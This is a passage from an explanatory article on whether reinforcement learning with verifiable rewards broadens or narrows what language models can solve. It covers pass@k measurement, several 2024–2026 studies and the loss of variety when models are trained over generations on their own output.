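A network trained to imitate one very strong source, by contrast, fell short of it. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter network on about 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess engine. In fast online games against people, the network reached a rating of 2,895, higher than nearly all human players. In the researchers' tournament, however, it rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,706, a gap at which the network would be expected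 to score about 9% against Stockfish. With only one engine, there were no independent evaluations to average, and the network had to match the results of a search without searching.

### The dispute over problems out of reach

RLVR can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 60% of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

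Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern across several model families and algorithms in their 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. With a 32-billion-parameter model on one maths benchmark, the original led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The original models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often, and that distillation from a stronger model can add new ones.

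Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA replied the same year in *ProRL* that earlier experiments were too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including maths, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt, and it improved most on tasks where the original was weakest. The original had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, so some of the ability may have come from that model.

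Which side a result supports can depend on the starting point. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used the Countdown task, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers could also measure what share the model found. The table gives percentages for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
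|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

The final model solved more problems in 256 attempts than the original did, but far fewer than the model at step 50. Fewer than 3% of the original's answers were in a valid format, so much of the early improvement may come from learning how to present an answer.

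The later losses happened mostly at the first step of a solution. Zhou and Li picked openings that the final model rarely used and supplied only the first number and operation, such as "Let me try: 4 *". This raised the share of the final model's attempts that completed a valid solution with the chosen opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same help, the step-50 model reached 11.3%. The final model had become better at finishing these solutions but rarely started them. Blending some of its later layers with those from step 50 increased the share of solutions it found by 37% without lowering pass@1.

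### Training only on problems with no successes

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the losses on the problems that standard training spends its time on. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a small increase in p raises it at the rate k·(1 − p)^(k−1). At p = 1/8, pass@256 already differs from 100% by less than one part in a trillion. A problem with one success in eight attempts therefore has almost nothing left to add to pass@256. Training on it can still make the model more reliable at that problem, but it also concentrates probability on the solutions that the model already prefers.

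Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, updating it only on those with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the original model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the declines grew with the number of successes.

A model can learn even from problems it always fails. GRPO gets no signal from these problems because all attempts earn the same reward, but Yuan and colleagues gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.7, another 0.299 and the right answer 0.001. If training halves the first probability and the others grow in proportion, the right answer's probability rises to about 0.002. This would raise pass@256 from 23% to 43%,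 although training included no correct attempts.

The original model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails every time it is tested. If it has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

Their full method gives most weight to problems with no successes, some to problems with one to three, and none to the rest. The table compares its pass@256 with REINFORCE's, a simple reinforcement-learning method that trains on all the problems.

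| Benchmark | Original | REINFORCE | Weighted towards failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The weighted method also raised pass@1 on all four benchmarks, by 2.5 to 12.7 points. But at 256 attempts, it mostly prevented losses. The only sizeable gain over the original was three more problems solved on AIME, in a single training run.

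Yuan and colleagues also checked how many of the individual gains and losses under standard training could be due to chance. The original model failed 265 held-out problems in all 256 attempts. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of these, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the original had solved. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed, a single correct answer is equally likely to turn up before or after training, so one new success is weak evidence of a gain. Five successes would all come after training only about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 gains met that standard, compared with 32 of the 152 losses, so the evidence for losses is stronger than the evidence for new abilities.

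Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, treats the hardest problems in the opposite way. A solution that the model produces 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups of eight attempts, and updates from other problems may erase it from the shared weights before training reinforces it. Zhou therefore has the original model try each problem eight times. Training uses GRPO as usual on problems it solves at least once, and on the rest only keeps the model close to the original.

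On a set of olympiad problems, this raised pass@256 to 73.0%, averaged over three seeds, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the original model. Both approaches try to preserve rare correct answers, one by making wrong answers less likely and the other by limiting how much the model changes. They differ on easier problems, where Zhou keeps the updates that Yuan and colleagues blame. The experiments used different models and training problems, so we can't tell from their scores which is right.

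### Longer chains from more reliable steps

RLVR could also make new problems solvable without teaching any new step. If a solution needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations in invented number systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. In one system, letters stand for numbers, and combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. On average, the trained models solved 22.6% of the tasks that the originals had failed in all 128 attempts, where solving a task meant succeeding in at least one of eight attempts. Their mean success rate on the tasks they solved was about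 60%. A model's accuracy on whole chains correlated with the product of its accuracies on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Both sides can claim this result. Wang and colleagues count a task as a new ability if the original practically never solves it. But a model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues would therefore say that the original could already solve the task. A model that needs 1,000 attempts to analyse a set of accounts is useless to the magazine, so the practical gain is real under either definition.

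The models' average reward started near zero even on single operations, so part of the improvement may come from learning the notation or the answer format.

### Looking for changes inside the model

If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only changes which solutions a model prefers, its internal handling of reasoning might stay the same. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in that internal handling at 13 points during RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, to detect the mistakes.

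Bangera and Gupta scored the probes by how often a flawed solution gets a higher error rating than a sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the main kind of mistake, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, a range no wider than the measurement error. They used another probe to tell early versions of the model from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to 0.5 at the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changed the model's outputs but not its reasoning.

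That goes further than the evidence. The first version they examined had already trained for 200 steps, so the experiment can't show what changed at the start. Accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% during the period they studied, which leaves little improvement to explain. The probes also covered only three kinds of planted error in school arithmetic, and a model could learn to combine steps better without changing how it represents those errors. The trained model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is only about three more of the 128 problems.

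### What pass@k can and cannot show

Researchers usually estimate pass@k from a larger batch of n attempts, of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. One correct answer in 256 attempts gives a pass@128 of 50%. This tells a developer what to expect from k attempts and a reliable checker. If the magazine can check revenue figures automatically, it may prefer an original with a high pass@256. For questions it can't check, it has no way to pick out the one correct answer in 256, so pass@1 matters more.

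A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. More attempts narrow this range but make lucky guesses more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts each and 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions to hard problems and found that the original models sometimes reached the answer through valid reasoning.

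The score also depends on the answer format, the temperature and the length limit. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box, the original model's scores rose on every benchmark. Under a stricter rule, some of the trained model's improvement in formatting would have looked like new ability.

### Losses over generations

Training for the highest average reward doesn't protect any particular skill. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the Llama and Gemma models improved most on operations they had been bad at, but got noticeably worse at some they had mastered. Qwen models lost much less. Even small losses add up when each successor becomes the original for the next one. If every generation keeps 98% of what the previous one could do, the tenth successor keeps 82% of what the first model could do.

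Variety can disappear even when no answer is wrong. Suppose 1% of the magazine's items open with a question, and it trains each successor on 100 items written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 opens with a question, in which case a successor that copies its training data exactly would never open with one either. If each generation copies n random items from the one before, the chance that two randomly chosen items differ shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation. With 100 items, about 90% of the variety remains after ten generations and 37% after a hundred.

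In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, each time on text written by its predecessor. Rare content tended to disappear first, and later generations increasingly produced text that the original model would hardly ever write. The researchers called this decline model collapse. It was much smaller when they kept 10% of the human-written text in each round.

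Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues showed the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the outcome depends on whether new text replaces the old. They proved this for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the error after n generations is n times the error after one. If the data accumulates instead, the factor is

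1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with language models showed the same contrast, though the exact bound applies only to the simple case.

A verifier that keeps wrong answers out of the training data can't bring back correct ones that the model has stopped writing. The magazine should therefore keep its human-written items in every round of training and compare each new model with the first one as well as the previous one. If it compares only with the previous one, it will see a loss of 2% each time and may never notice that the total has reached 18%.
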